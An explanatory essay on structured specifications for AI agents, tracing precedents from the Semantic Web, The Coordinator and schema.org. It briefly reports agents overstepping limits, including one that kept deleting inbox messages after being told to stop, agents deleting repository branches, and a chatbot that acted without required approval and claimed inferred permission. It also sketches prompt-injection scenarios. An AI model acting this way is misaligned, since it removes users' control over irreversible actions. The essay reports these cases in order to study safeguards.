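# Will people write structured specifications of what they want from AI agents?

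## What is a structured specification, and which safety plans need one?

A structured specification states what someone wants in fixed fields, rules or formulas instead of free prose. Tax forms and the filters on a flight-search site are examples. Such specifications have become a safety question because of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. Agents can call tools that send email, delete files or pay for things. Several plans for keeping agents safe assume that users, developers or companies will state their wishes, limits or values precisely enough for a machine to check an agent's actions against them.

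### One trip, four versions

Suppose someone wants a weekend in Denver for under $500. The obvious way to put this to an agent is a sentence:

> Book me a trip to Denver from Friday 12 March to Sunday 14 March for under $500.

The companies that build such systems expect users to give about this much detail. When Google launched AP2, its payment protocol for agents, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an example in which a user asks for travel and lodging and gives only the dates, location and budget. The sentence specifies those three things, but not whether the $500 covers the hotel, whether a 5 a.m. departure is acceptable, what the agent should do if nothing fits, or whether it may pay without asking. A language model can fill each gap with a plausible guess, and the user may never learn that it guessed.

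Also, nothing forces the agent to follow the sentence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

The same wish in typed fields might look like this:

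```
destination:      Denver
depart:           2027-03-12
return:           2027-03-14
budget_usd:       500
budget_covers:    flight, hotel
earliest_flight:  (blank)
if_nothing_fits:  ask
```

The hotel question now has an answer, and anyone can see from the blank line that the departure time is still missing. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) say the main benefit is that a gap that would otherwise stay hidden inside the model becomes a visible decision about whether to ask, look something up or stop. In their example, an employee's trip needs rebooking because a vendor moved a meeting. The specification's fields require the agent to use airline data less than 15 minutes old and to ask if the meeting time is missing. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise, it must go to a human. The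 proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb report no trial of it.

Fields can express only the wishes their designer foresaw. *ChinaTravel* (2024), a test for travel-planning agents, criticises an earlier test that covered only five concepts: total budget, room rules, room types, cuisines and means of transport. A traveller could not use those to limit spending on meals alone, or to require arrival in Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day. Fields also don't guarantee precision. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) proposes that people state requests under eight headings, including what, why, who and when, in a standard data format that software turns back into prose for the model. The request is structured, but a purpose entered under "why" is as vague as it would be in an ordinary sentence.

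A third version drops the trip and covers permissions:

```
spend money:                  ask
send or publish information:  allow
delete something:             never
access private information:   ask
```

These are the four categories that Yan gave to people without a software background. Each line is a standing rule, which the user sets in advance to cover a whole class of later actions. On the Denver trip, the agent could email the hotel freely but would have to stop before paying and get a runtime approval, which is a yes or no to that single action. The rules help limit overreach, meaning actions beyond what the task called for. They carry over to later tasks, but they contain nothing about Denver, March or $500. If the user had chosen "allow" for spending, the rule would have covered both a $40 charge and a $4,000 one.

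The last version is a logical formula:

```
flight(to = Denver, out = 12 March, back = 14 March)
  ∧ hotel(city = Denver, nights = 2)
  ∧ total_price < 500
  ∧ user_confirmed = true
  → pay
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that the agent may pay once every condition above it holds. The pattern comes from *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025), which presents VeriSafe Agent, a system that supervises agents operating phone apps. A language model first translates the user's sentence into rules of this kind. When the agent is about to tap a button, code inside the app works out what state the tap would produce, and ordinary software checks the rule against that state. If a condition fails, the tap never reaches the app. The app's developers must declare beforehand which states matter. Each condition in the system's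 language compares one variable with one constant, so the formula could not add the flight and hotel prices, and some app would have to supply the trip's total.

Other notations can express order and time. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses linear temporal logic, which can express that one event must come before another, that something must eventually happen, or that it must never happen. The travel example in *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) includes a condition that total charges must stay within the user's budget throughout a session, even if someone plants text in a search result to steer the agent toward a more expensive booking.

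A formula is the strictest version and the hardest to write. The writer has to settle details that the sentence left open, such as whether exactly $500 is acceptable, and can't include the preference for a quiet hotel until someone defines "quiet" in terms of something software can observe.

### Intent, constraint, value, and who writes them

The intent is the outcome the person wants from the task, in this case being in Denver for the weekend. A constraint is a limit on what the agent may do while pursuing that outcome, such as the $500 cap. Kumar and Jha's example includes another constraint, a rule that strips the user's name, email address and passport number from queries to outside search services.

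A value annotation is a structured record of what a person cares about, meant to guide choices that no rule covers. Suppose the airline cancels the Friday flight. The agent can book an overnight bus or a Saturday flight that loses half the weekend, and both cost less than $500. The traveller's intent and the cap don't determine which to book, but a note that she cares more about sleep than about hours in the city would. Checking whether the agent followed the note is much harder than checking a price. The nearest existing practice is Constitutional AI, a training method that shapes a model with a list of principles written in prose. Kumar and Jha grant that non-specialists can write such a list, but object that the principles end up in the model's weights, where nobody can audit them separately or combine them with another team's.

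Three parties could write any of this. The end user knows whether the hotel counts towards the $500. The developer or deploying business, such as an app maker or an employer with a travel policy, knows what its systems can do and what it will permit. The AI company can set terms for everyone who uses its models.

Who writes a rule makes a practical difference. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine one policy for all users that lets an agent share passport details only with recognised airlines. It would be too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist service and too loose for one who never wants to share a passport. Some limits, however, cannot come from the person making the request. They give the example of a customer-service agent, which must help customers with different goals without letting each customer decide what they are allowed to do.

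### Readable and checkable

Before language models, a program could use a statement of what someone wanted only if it was in a form that a programmer had anticipated. The statement had to be structured to be machine-readable, that is, in a form that software can take in and use. Language models removed that requirement. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that applies whatever written policy a developer gives it at the moment of use. A gaming forum, for example, can write its own policy on posts about cheating and revise it without retraining the model.

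Agents' permissions are moving in the same direction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that on several plans its coding agent would stop asking the user for permission and instead send each tool call to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks the action. So for many purposes the Denver sentence is enough as written, and the typed fields look like wasted effort.

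Prose still cannot make a statement machine-checkable, meaning precise enough that ordinary software can decide whether an action complies, without a model's judgement. A program that compares $490 with $500 gets the same answer every time, whatever the agent has read on a web page. A model that reads "keep it reasonable" has to interpret the phrase and can get it wrong. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. A second model can catch many such errors but can also make the same ones, which is why Lee, Im and colleagues used logic instead of a model for the final check in VeriSafe Agent.

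Structure does not guarantee that kind of check either. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot with a permission set to "Needs approval", it sometimes went ahead without asking. In one case it created an email draft, then wrote that it had inferred permission from the request. Yan's rules have a milder version of this problem, because in the software Yan built to apply them, a model has to decide which tools count as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools it had not seen before, some deliberately chosen to be ambiguous, the model's main label matched the human labellers' 90% of the time.

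Software may be unable to check some of the things people want. Kumar and Jha imagine a bank's AI assistant that reads a news item with a hidden instruction and drafts an email advising a client to wire money. They propose that material from the news feed may inform a summary but may not produce content that recommends an action, and they call this constraint enforceable. Ordinary software can check a price cap, but it is hard to see how it could decide whether a sentence recommends an action, because that requires understanding the sentence.

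Researchers have not yet found a form of specification that is both easy to write and strict. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users shape an agent's permissions. They checked each system for three properties: it requires little work from the user, its specifications have a formal grounding, and its enforcement does not rely on a model's judgement. Every system had at least one of these properties, but none fully achieved all three.

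### Verification and validation

A checkable statement can still misstate what a person wants. Verification means checking that a program or action meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification says what the person meant. Software engineers have long expressed the difference as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. Course slides at UC Irvine present these questions beside definitions from a 1984 article by Barry Boehm.

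Suppose the agent finds a flight for $310 and a hotel for $180. The total is $490, which satisfies the formula, so the agent books both. At check-in, the hotel adds a fee of $35 a night, which brings the cost of the weekend to $560. If the traveller meant $500 for everything, verification succeeded but validation failed. The formula can just as easily be too strict. If the traveller meant $500 for the flight alone, they would lose a good $450 fare, because the software would correctly reject any hotel that brought the total above $500.

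Translating a prose request into a specification can add details that nobody stated. The running example for VeriSafe Agent is a request to reserve a restaurant before 7 p.m. Lee and colleagues' formula for it requires the date to be today, although the request mentions no date. That guess is probably right, but the software will enforce it as strictly as everything the user did say, and verification cannot expose it.

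VeriPlan addresses this by translating its formulas back into plain language and asking the user whether they are accurate. The user has to be asked because, as Lahiri (2026) writes about code in *Intent Formalization*, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

### The plans that depend on such statements

Five kinds of safety plan need somebody to write, or at least approve, a statement of this sort.

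- Enforced permission rules need users, or administrators on their behalf, to decide in advance which classes of action an agent may take, must ask about or may never take. Software between the agent and its tools then applies the rules.
- Payment mandates are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts the mandate, the user approves limits such as a budget, and merchants and payment firms check the purchase against them in ordinary code.
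- Formally verified code needs a developer to state what a program must do in a logical language, so that a proof tool can check it for every possible input. An AI may write the first draft.
- AI systems with proven safety properties need a formal statement of what the system must not bring about, along with a model of the world in which to test it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) would ideally have society settle the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation, while specialists do much of the formal work.
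- Collected value statements need large numbers of ordinary people to record what they care about, in a form that an AI company can use to train or steer its models.

These plans require very different amounts of work. A shopper can approve a budget in seconds, while a formal definition of harm is still a research problem. But all of them depend on whether people will write these statements and whether the statements will be right. In the Denver example, these two requirements conflict. Almost anyone will type a place, two dates and a number, but that version leaves the hotel unsettled. The formula settles it, though few travellers would write one without help.

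## Why did people not label their web pages and messages for machines?

Computer scientists were asking people to write for machines long before AI agents existed. The Coordinator, an email program of the 1980s, had its users mark messages as requests, offers or promises. The most ambitious attempt was the Semantic Web, a project that began in the late 1990s to add machine-readable facts to ordinary web pages. Most email went on without such marks, and most web authors never labelled their pages. Language models have weakened some of the reasons people didn't do this, but others apply to AI agents almost unchanged.

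### What the Semantic Web asked of authors

In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, and his co-authors described software agents that would visit web pages and run errands for people. Hogan recounts one such errand in *The Semantic Web*, a review of the project's first two decades. An agent looks for a health-care provider near the user's home, checks the insurer's website for coverage and another site for ratings, and then matches free appointments with the user's calendar.

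Because software could not yet read ordinary prose, authors had to state such facts in RDF (Resource Description Framework), a format in which every statement has three parts: a thing, a property and a value. Suppose the hotel in the Denver example has a page that reads "Harbor House, near Union Station. Rooms $90 a night." In simplified form, its labels might be:

```
HarborHouse   type          Hotel
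HarborHouse   city          Denver
HarborHouse   room_price    90
HarborHouse   nightly_fee   35
```

Real RDF uses web addresses for most of these names so that software can tell apart two hotels called Harbor House. With the fourth line, a simple program could have caught the fee that pushed the Denver weekend over budget.

The program can use that line only if it has a definition of `nightly_fee`. Hotels therefore had to agree on a shared vocabulary, or ontology, which defines the terms and how they relate. Software could then combine statements from different sites. In an example from *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview* (Shirky, 2003), one statement names Clay Shirky as the creator of a website and another gives Brooklyn as the creator's home, so a program can infer that Shirky lives in Brooklyn.

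All this work often brought authors little. Publishers had no reason to label data until applications used it, and developers had no reason to build those applications until the data existed. Hogan writes that advocates persuaded some organisations to publish anyway, by implicitly promising that applications would follow. The applications did not appear, and many of the datasets went offline. In May 2019 Hogan surveyed the Semantic Web community's mailing list. Of the 112 people who rated how far the 2001 vision had come true, 60 chose one of the two lowest points on a five-point scale, and nobody chose the highest.

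### Effort and honesty

Doctorow's *Metacrap* (2001) had called the idea a pipe-dream at the outset. It lists seven obstacles to reliable metadata (data about data, such as a page's title or keywords). Two concern effort, one concerns honesty, three concern the lack of a neutral vocabulary, and one is that people are poor observers of themselves.

Under "People are lazy", Doctorow points to music files on Napster, a file-sharing service. Some had no title or artist, although the usual software could fetch both with one click. By "People are stupid", he means that people are careless. A search of eBay for "plam" found nine listings that misspelled "Palm Pilot", a brand of handheld computer. Misspelled listings attract fewer bids and sell for less, so these sellers were losing money by not checking their spelling.

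A language model removes most of the effort of writing labels. It could produce the four lines for Harbor House in seconds and would correct "plam". For many errands an agent no longer needs labels, because it can read the page itself. Hogan considered the objection that machine learning would make the Semantic Web redundant, and replied that doing such errands on unlabelled pages would require an unprecedented, general form of AI. Language models have made that reply out of date, but they do not solve the eBay problem. When a model drafts a person's specification, someone still has to read it closely enough to catch a wrong word, and Doctorow's sellers failed to do that even when their own money was at stake.

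Honesty is an obstacle because people publish labels in competition with each other, and a false label can give them an advantage. The best-known case is the keywords meta tag, which lets the author of a web page list keywords in a part of its HTML code that visitors don't see. Several search engines of the 1990s used that list to decide which searches a page should match, so many authors made the effort to fill it in. The same incentive led some to add popular search terms unrelated to the page, or to repeat one term dozens of times, which readers wouldn't notice. Search engines gradually stopped relying on the tag, and in 2009 Google announced that its web ranking ignored it.

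Doctorow preferred to rely on evidence that people leave behind for other reasons. Google ranked pages partly by links from other authors, and he thought this was far more reliable than authors' descriptions of their own pages. Hogan likewise answers the objection about dishonest labels by pointing to methods that use links to estimate which sources deserve trust.

Language models do not remove a hotel's incentive to mislead. Harbor House gains from leaving out its nightly fee whether its page is in RDF or in English, and a page can also include text written to mislead an agent. This obstacle matters less for a person who sets a budget for her own agent, since she has no rival to beat and little reason to lie. Other parties that supply labels have more reason to lie, such as a merchant who describes a price or a developer who describes what a tool does.

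She may still be wrong about herself. Doctorow recalls that when the ratings company Nielsen had families keep viewing diaries, the results leaned heavily towards *Masterpiece Theater* and *Sesame Street*. Set-top boxes that recorded the channel showed much less respectable habits. He exaggerates for comic effect and gives no figures, but the same problem applies directly to value annotations. A model that writes up the diary will reproduce its errors. If it also has the set-top data, it can point out the mismatch, but it cannot tell whether the person wants an agent to serve her habits or the better intentions she expressed in the diary.

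### No neutral vocabulary

The other three obstacles would remain even if every author were diligent and honest. First, no scheme of categories is neutral. A maker of small, efficient washing machines would put energy consumption at the top of the hierarchy, while a maker of flashy ones would put colour there. Second, any agreed measure favours the products that score well on it, so each company on a standards committee will push for measures that suit its own. Third, reasonable people describe the same thing differently. Doctorow's example is a viewer who insists that he is doing cultural anthropology, not watching cartoons.

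Shirky's objection is deeper, because it concerns statements that everyone accepts. He combines "the creator of this site lives in Brooklyn" with "people who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent". A program would conclude that Shirky, who created the site, has the accent, but he doesn't. People understand that the second statement is a generalisation with exceptions, but it has the same form as a rule without any. Permission rules have the same weakness. Someone who sets "delete something: never" probably doesn't mean to protect a temporary file that the agent created a minute ago, but ordinary software will apply the rule to it.

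Shirky also argues that the more consistent a standard's meanings have to be, the harder the standard is to spread, because large groups can agree on less than small ones. His example of success is RSS autodiscovery, which used an existing HTML tag to show software where to find a blog's feed, without describing what the blog means. It went from suggestion to working software within days.

In reply, Hogan argues that the Semantic Web benefits from agreement but doesn't need complete agreement. Authors can pick different vocabularies, and software can map one onto another where they overlap. Institutions had the will and organisation to build SNOMED CT, a detailed medical vocabulary, and schema.org, a simpler vocabulary that search engines reward, has spread widely. He answers the complaint about cost by noting that most websites already keep their facts in databases, which export tools can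 turn into RDF automatically. These are good replies for organisations with staff and databases, but they are less useful for an individual who has to put a wish into words for the first time.

In *"Metacrap" and the History of the Semantic Web* (Target and Doctorow, 2018), an email exchange, Sinclair Target asks whether the Semantic Web failed for the reasons in Doctorow's essay. Doctorow answers that any failure is complex, but that "impossibility" is usually the deciding factor. He says the effort had some useful by-products, including a workforce fluent in RDF and in XML, another data format. His forecast about ordinary authors has held up well, but the spread of schema.org shows that "impossible" was too strong for labelling in general.

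Language models solve the easy part of the vocabulary problem. A model can recognise that "resort fee", "amenity charge" and `nightly_fee` are probably the same thing, which once required a committee or a hand-made mapping. But it cannot settle a real disagreement about what "price" includes. If the hotel excludes the fee and the traveller includes it, a translation between their terms still has to use one definition or the other.

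### An email program with a menu of intentions

The Coordinator is the closest precedent for stating intent to a machine because it had people declare what they were trying to do, whereas RDF labels describe things. Action Technologies sold the program for IBM-compatible PCs, and its design grew out of work by Fernando Flores and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd. They drew on speech act theory, which treats many utterances as actions. For example, someone who says "I'll send it by Friday" makes a commitment as well as conveying information.

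In the system Winograd (1987) describes in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, a user started a piece of business by choosing "Request" or "Offer" from a menu. For a request, she filled in the addressee, a category and a short description of the action. The screen then showed "What is your request?", and she could type anything she liked. Finally, she could enter dates for the reply, the finished work and an alert, all of them optional.

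The recipient answered from a second menu, with choices such as promise, decline and counter-offer. Once he had promised, the menu dropped "decline" and let him report that the work was complete, or cancel with or without a new promise. The program tracked these moves, so it could list everything a user had promised and every reply she was still waiting for.

The software used only what people had declared and never interpreted the text, so a request between two people who often had lunch together could simply read "Noon?". According to Winograd, users did not experience these declarations as extra annotation work, because the menus replaced some of the typing. Many replies needed only the ready-made sentence, such as "I promise to do as you request." But he is describing his own design and gives no measurements.

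*Do Categories Have Politics?* (Suchman, 1993) cites field reports in which users took up some parts of the system and ignored others. Lucy Suchman, then a researcher at Xerox, did not see this mainly as a usability problem. Studies of real conversation show that the meaning of a remark often depends on how the other person responds, so a sender who must choose a label first has to settle a meaning that is still open. The labels also create a record that people can later use to hold each other to account. She concluded that the system carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over the members of an organisation. Its makers had written that it worked best where authority and obligations were already stable, and she took this to mean that it reproduced the existing order. Suchman (1995) later summarised the core of the argument as the question of who gets to define the categories.

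Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answers with the story of his grandfather's small business. His grandfather could at first keep the takings in his pocket, but as the business grew, it needed proper accounts. Although bookkeeping forces everyone into the same categories, strangers in different cities could not check each other's figures or make a deal without them. Winograd thought explicit requests and promises served the same purpose in large organisations.

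However, Winograd conceded that explicit statements of intention suit some situations better than others, that the people whose work the categories describe must help to create them, and that it is dangerous to believe any such record captures everything that matters. He also reported that these systems had done much better with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that people welcome structure where they already struggle with paper forms, and resent it where they have been writing freely. He gives no numbers for this either, but if he is right, people should resist structured instructions less with agents that handle purchase approvals than with agents they talk to in a chat window.

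A language model can now read "could you send me that report?" and label it a request without the sender choosing from a menu. This removes the sender's work but leaves Suchman's question open, since someone still decides which labels exist, and the sender may never see the one her message received. The label is also now a guess, whereas a user of The Coordinator who chose "Promise" had explicitly made a promise. In Michael and Roesner's trial, the Claude chatbot was similarly guessing when it inferred permission for an email draft.

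### Who does the work and who benefits

Suchman's dispute with Winograd was partly about who gains from the labels. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) treats this as a practical matter. Its main finding is that software for groups (computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW) fails when some people have to do extra work and others get the benefit.

Grudin's opening example is automatic meeting scheduling. The software checks everyone's electronic calendar and picks a time when all are free. The person who calls the meeting, usually a manager, benefits, but the staff have to keep electronic calendars that they would not otherwise use. If they don't, the software finds every hour open and books meetings over their other commitments. Email was a rare exception, because everyone sends and receives it, so they share the work and the benefits about equally. Grudin also cites a study in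 which one group of users rejected The Coordinator, largely because of the effort needed to learn it.

People sometimes pretend to comply instead of refusing openly. Grudin describes an employee who reported a priority problem in a project-management system and then began to receive automatic demands for progress reports to the chief executive. Staff stopped reporting priority problems. When the system alerted an administrator that nobody was using it, staff wrote programs that opened files from time to time and changed the dates. This was enough to pass the system's monitoring, but the data were worthless, and the company quietly withdrew the system. Grudin heard the story through personal communication, so it is an anecdote, but it describes a failure that is worse for safety than an empty form, because the records look complete but contain no real information.

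For AI agents, who does the work and who benefits depends on whose specification it is. A shopper who caps her agent's spending does the work and gets the protection, although she does the work now to prevent an accident that might never have happened anyway. An employee who fills in a specification so that her company can pass an audit is working for someone else's benefit, as Grudin's staff were, and so is a member of the public who records her values to help an AI company train a model. Language models reduce the work without changing who benefits. They also make it much easier to do what those employees did, because a model can fill any required field with plausible text.

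Grudin doubted that ordinary language would get around the problem. By 1985, ventures to let people query databases in English had taken about 1,000 developers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and none had made a profit. He imagines a user who asks for the average secretary's salary at the United Nations and gets an inflated figure because the software has included the Secretary-General. Language models have removed most of that difficulty. He also speculated that people themselves turn to more formal language when they are unsure of their audience, expect little chance to correct a misunderstanding and want a precise response. This is still relevant, because all three conditions apply to someone who gives an agent a credit card and leaves it to work overnight.

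### Why people resist formal structure

People sometimes refuse to write structure even when they would benefit from it themselves. In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall drew on years of building interactive systems and watching people use them. They concluded that users were often unwilling or unable to make structure explicit, and that they rejected or worked around software that required it. These conclusions come from experience rather than a controlled test, but the four reasons the paper gives for this still suggest useful questions to ask about any specification for an agent.

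The first reason is effort. A user has to learn the notation, and also has to stop in the middle of a task to decide which category each thought belongs to and how the pieces relate. Language models weaken this reason the most, although the user still has to check the result.

People also know things that they cannot put into words. A traveller may recognise a depressing hotel from one photograph without being able to say why. A model can draw out some of this knowledge by showing her three hotels and having her say which she would reject. But her answers are only examples, and the model still has to guess the rule behind them.

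Another problem is premature commitment, where a form requires an answer before the person has one. *Tenfold*, a retrospective by the software research lab Ink & Switch, warns that users then enter bogus information. For example, a traveller with no budget in mind might type 500 to get past a required field, and the software would later enforce the number as if she had meant it. Shipman and Marshall proposed incremental formalisation, in which people start with loose notes and add structure as it becomes clear, with suggestions from the software. Language models are very well suited to this. But a check on an agent's payment is useful only if it exists before the agent pays, so the traveller can delay setting a budget only until then.

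The last reason is that the right structure depends on the situation. On a work trip, the employer's fare limit and the time of the meeting matter most. On holiday, the same traveller might care about the view and not mind arriving late. A model can rewrite a specification for each trip in seconds if it detects that the situation has changed. Standing rules are harder to adapt this way, because they have to hold from one trip to the next.

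*How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compares the histories of notations in fields such as music, dance, chemistry and programming. It points out that when AI turns informal requests into formal ones, it relies on formalisms that people and the model already know. Dates, prices and cities have long had agreed notations, so a model can fill in most of the Denver form from one sentence. In the histories the paper compares, new notations usually began among people working together, and their users revised them as new people and situations tested them. Nobody has yet developed a notation in this way for a traveller's preference for sleep over hours in the city, so a model asked to record that preference has to make up the categories itself.

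## Why did schema.org and a few other formats succeed?

About half of all web pages now have labels for machines, even though advocates of the Semantic Web failed to persuade most authors to write them. The most common vocabulary for these labels is schema.org, which the major search engines launched in 2011. It spread because search engines rewarded site owners for adding labels, and because this took the owners little work and often none.

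### A reward for labels

Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, who worked on schema.org at Google and Microsoft, describe its origins in *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* (2015). A few narrow vocabularies had already spread, each serving one kind of widely used application. RSS, for example, brought headlines from users' favourite news sources to personalised home pages such as My Yahoo. A vocabulary for the whole web needed an equally broad application, and search was the one that worked.

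Yahoo, and then Google, began to use a page's labels to add details to its entry in the search results. Google now calls these entries rich results. For example, a recipe's entry might show a rating and a cooking time. *A Web-scale Study of the Adoption and Evolution of the schema.org Vocabulary* (Meusel, Bizer and Paulheim, 2015) describes this more prominent display as site owners' main motive for adding labels.

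A few hundred thousand sites soon added labels. But the search engines supported only about ten subjects, such as recipes and events. Each subject had a separate vocabulary, and different search engines recommended different vocabularies. Most site owners were confused and added nothing. Those who added labels often got the format wrong, so the search engines needed complex software to read them. According to Guha and colleagues, this software broke as easily as the older programs that had extracted facts from unlabelled pages.

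In 2011 Bing, Google and Yahoo replaced these vocabularies with a single one, schema.org, for people, places, events, products, offers and much else. Yandex, a Russian search engine, joined later. A hotel could now label its page once for all of these search engines. In 2015, 31.3% of a sample of 10 billion pages had schema.org labels, up from 22% a year earlier, and Guha and colleagues estimated that at least 12 million sites used them. The average labelled page contained 26 statements about six things.

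Growth has continued since then. Brinkmann (2025) reports that the Web Data Commons project, which extracts labels from a public crawl of the web, found structured data on 5.7% of pages in 2010 and 51.25% in October 2024. These figures include other vocabularies, so they are not directly comparable with the 31.3%. The number of sites that label products rose from 581,000 in 2017 to 3.3 million. The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) chapter, which uses a different crawl, gives a similar overall figure of 50% of home pages.

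### Less work for writers

Schema.org's design also contributed to its success, according to Guha and colleagues, who point out that big companies have backed other standards that failed. Their rule was that when many people write data and few read it, the few should do the difficult part. Here, millions of sites publish labels, and only a handful of companies build the search engines that read them.

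One result is that a site owner has to supply very little. Until 2026, a page of frequently asked questions could earn a rich result from Google, and Google's *FAQ (FAQPage, Question, Answer) structured data* lists only four required fields: the list of questions, the text of each question, its answer, and the answer's text. In simplified form, Harbor House, the imaginary Denver hotel, could have written:

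```
type:      FAQPage
question:  Is there a nightly fee?
answer:    Yes, $35 a night.
```

Site owners also don't need to agree on names for the things they describe. Under the Semantic Web's stricter rules, every site that mentioned the singer Tori Amos would have had to identify her by the same web address. With schema.org, a site needs standard terms only for general ideas such as "musician" and "date of birth". It can describe the singer in its own way, and the search engine has to work out which descriptions refer to the same person.

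The optional `sameAs` field lets owners help by linking to a well-known page about the same thing, but few use it that way. The Web Almanac's *Structured data* (2024) chapter found that 4.53% of mobile pages used the field to link to Facebook, but only 0.17% linked to Wikidata and 0.13% to Wikipedia. This is probably because a Facebook link promotes the owner's profile, whereas a Wikidata link mainly helps whoever reads the labels.

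Schema.org's designers started with simple terms and added detail when site owners and developers asked for it. They also avoided categories that existed only to make the scheme tidy. For example, events, reservations and offers can all have a start date. A stricter system would have needed a parent category for them, but schema.org allows the same property on each. The documentation consists largely of examples to copy because, as Guha and colleagues write, "No one reads long specifications."

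The designers sometimes added terms that hardly anyone used. Guha and colleagues say this happened only with large vocabularies that "did not have a strong motivating application". Usage data that Google and schema.org released in June 2026 are consistent with this account. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that 485 of the 958 types in the data appeared on fewer than 1,000 domains each, while 12 appeared on more than 10 million. However, *About Usage Statistics* notes that the rarest group includes new terms and specialised ones, such as medical terms, which few sites could ever use.

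The drawback of this design is sloppy data. Meusel and colleagues note that sites often use terms that schema.org doesn't define, or use defined terms in the wrong place. A search engine can ignore a bad label and show an ordinary result, but if software that checks an agent's payments ignores a malformed spending limit, the agent has no limit.

### When software writes the labels

Many site owners never write labels themselves because their publishing software adds them. Guha and colleagues call support from such software, including add-ons for WordPress and Drupal, a key driver of schema.org's spread. In the 2026 data, several of the 12 most common types describe a site's structure, such as its pages and navigation trail, and PPC Land attributes them mainly to publishing software.

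RSS had spread in the same way. The number of feeds rose sharply once tools such as Blogger produced them automatically. Bloggers already typed headlines and posts for human readers, and the software copied them into a feed. Similarly, an airline or hotel can add labels to its confirmation email template once, and Gmail can then use them to remind each customer of the booking.

However, software can only copy information it already has. A booking system stores the dates and the price, but not whether the traveller meant the $500 to include the hotel.

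Automatic labels also make it hard to tell what people intend. Since 2024 some sites have published llms.txt, a file that gives language models a simplified version of the site. The Web Almanac's 2025 survey found it on about 2% of sites, although no Google service used it. Comments in 39.6% of the files showed that they came from a single search-optimisation plugin, so some of those sites' owners may not know they have one. If software fills in agent specifications by default, counts of them could mislead in the same way.

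### After Google withdrew the rewards

If people kept writing labels because of rich results, the labels should have become rarer once Google stopped showing those results. Google has been withdrawing them since 2023. That August, it limited FAQ results to well-known government and health sites and stopped showing how-to results on phones (*Changes to HowTo and FAQ rich results*, 2023). It stopped showing how-to results on desktops a month later. The marketing agency Portent's *Study* found that the share of sites with FAQ labels but no FAQ result rose from 46% in February 2023 to 83% that August.

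In June 2025 Google (2025) said it would drop seven more types, including fact checks and vehicle listings, because they were "not commonly used in Search". It later kept one of them, Book Actions. In May 2026 it ended FAQ results for all sites.

Most of the labels stayed. The 2024 Web Almanac found that FAQ labels had grown from 0.2% of desktop pages in 2022 to 0.6% in 2024, by which time most sites had lost the reward. How-to labels had always been rare and remained below 1%. In the May 2026 data, between 1 million and 10 million domains still had FAQ labels. Google removed its search-box feature in November 2024, but a year later the matching label, `SearchAction`, was still one of the two most common types on home pages.

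The reward may still have mattered. Google had told site owners that they could leave the old labels, so removing them would have been work for no benefit, and software kept producing them. But inertia can't explain why FAQ labels became more common, so some owners or their software must have added new ones.

One possible reason is that people had started to expect a different reward, which was being cited in AI answers. Marketers were promoting FAQ labels for this purpose, and the search consultant Lily Ray found roughly 168,000 pages that called the labels critical to it. Search Engine Journal's *SERP FAQ Removal & New Data Challenge Schema's AI Search Value* (2026) contrasts this advice with a test by Ahrefs, which makes search-marketing tools. Ahrefs compared 1,885 pages that had added schema.org labels with similar pages that had not. Citations rose by 2.4% in Google's AI Mode and 2.2%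 in ChatGPT, which could easily be chance, and fell by 4.6% in Google's AI Overviews. All the pages already had more than 100 citations in AI Overviews, so the labels might still help pages that AI systems have not yet found.

The evidence suggests that labels can outlast the reward that prompted them, but the counts also don't measure whether anyone keeps the labels accurate. If Harbor House raised its fee to $45 and nobody edited the FAQ, its page would count the same as before.

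### When is it worth writing?

A simple model explains most of this history. A person writes a statement when

p × b > c

where p is the chance that a reader acts on it, b is the writer's own benefit if that happens, and c is the cost of writing it and keeping it up to date. Here a "reader" can be a program. The benefit to everyone else doesn't count, which is why the people in Grudin's study who did extra work for their managers' benefit gave up. What matters for p and b is what the writer believes, so FAQ labels can spread on the hope of AI citations even if those citations never come.

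The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose Harbor House is deciding whether to label its prices for a year.

| Situation | Chance a reader acts | Benefit if it does | Expected benefit | Cost | Worth writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known program reads the labels | 1% | $1,500 | $15 | $200 | No |
| One search engine with its own vocabulary | 30% | $500 | $150 | $200 | No |
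| Three search engines with a shared vocabulary | 30% each | $500 each | $450 | $200 | Yes |
| No known reader, but a plugin writes the labels | 1% | $1,500 | $15 | $5 | Yes |

With three separate vocabularies, the hotel would pay $600 for an expected benefit of $450. Schema.org introduced a shared vocabulary, which reduces the hotel's cost to $200. The last row resembles llms.txt, which costs so little that a site owner may publish a file even with little reason to expect it to be read.

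The model also explains why labels remain after the reward ends. If keeping them accurate takes $50 of staff time a year, the hotel will stop updating them when the expected benefit falls below $50, but it has no reason to delete them because leaving them in place costs nothing.

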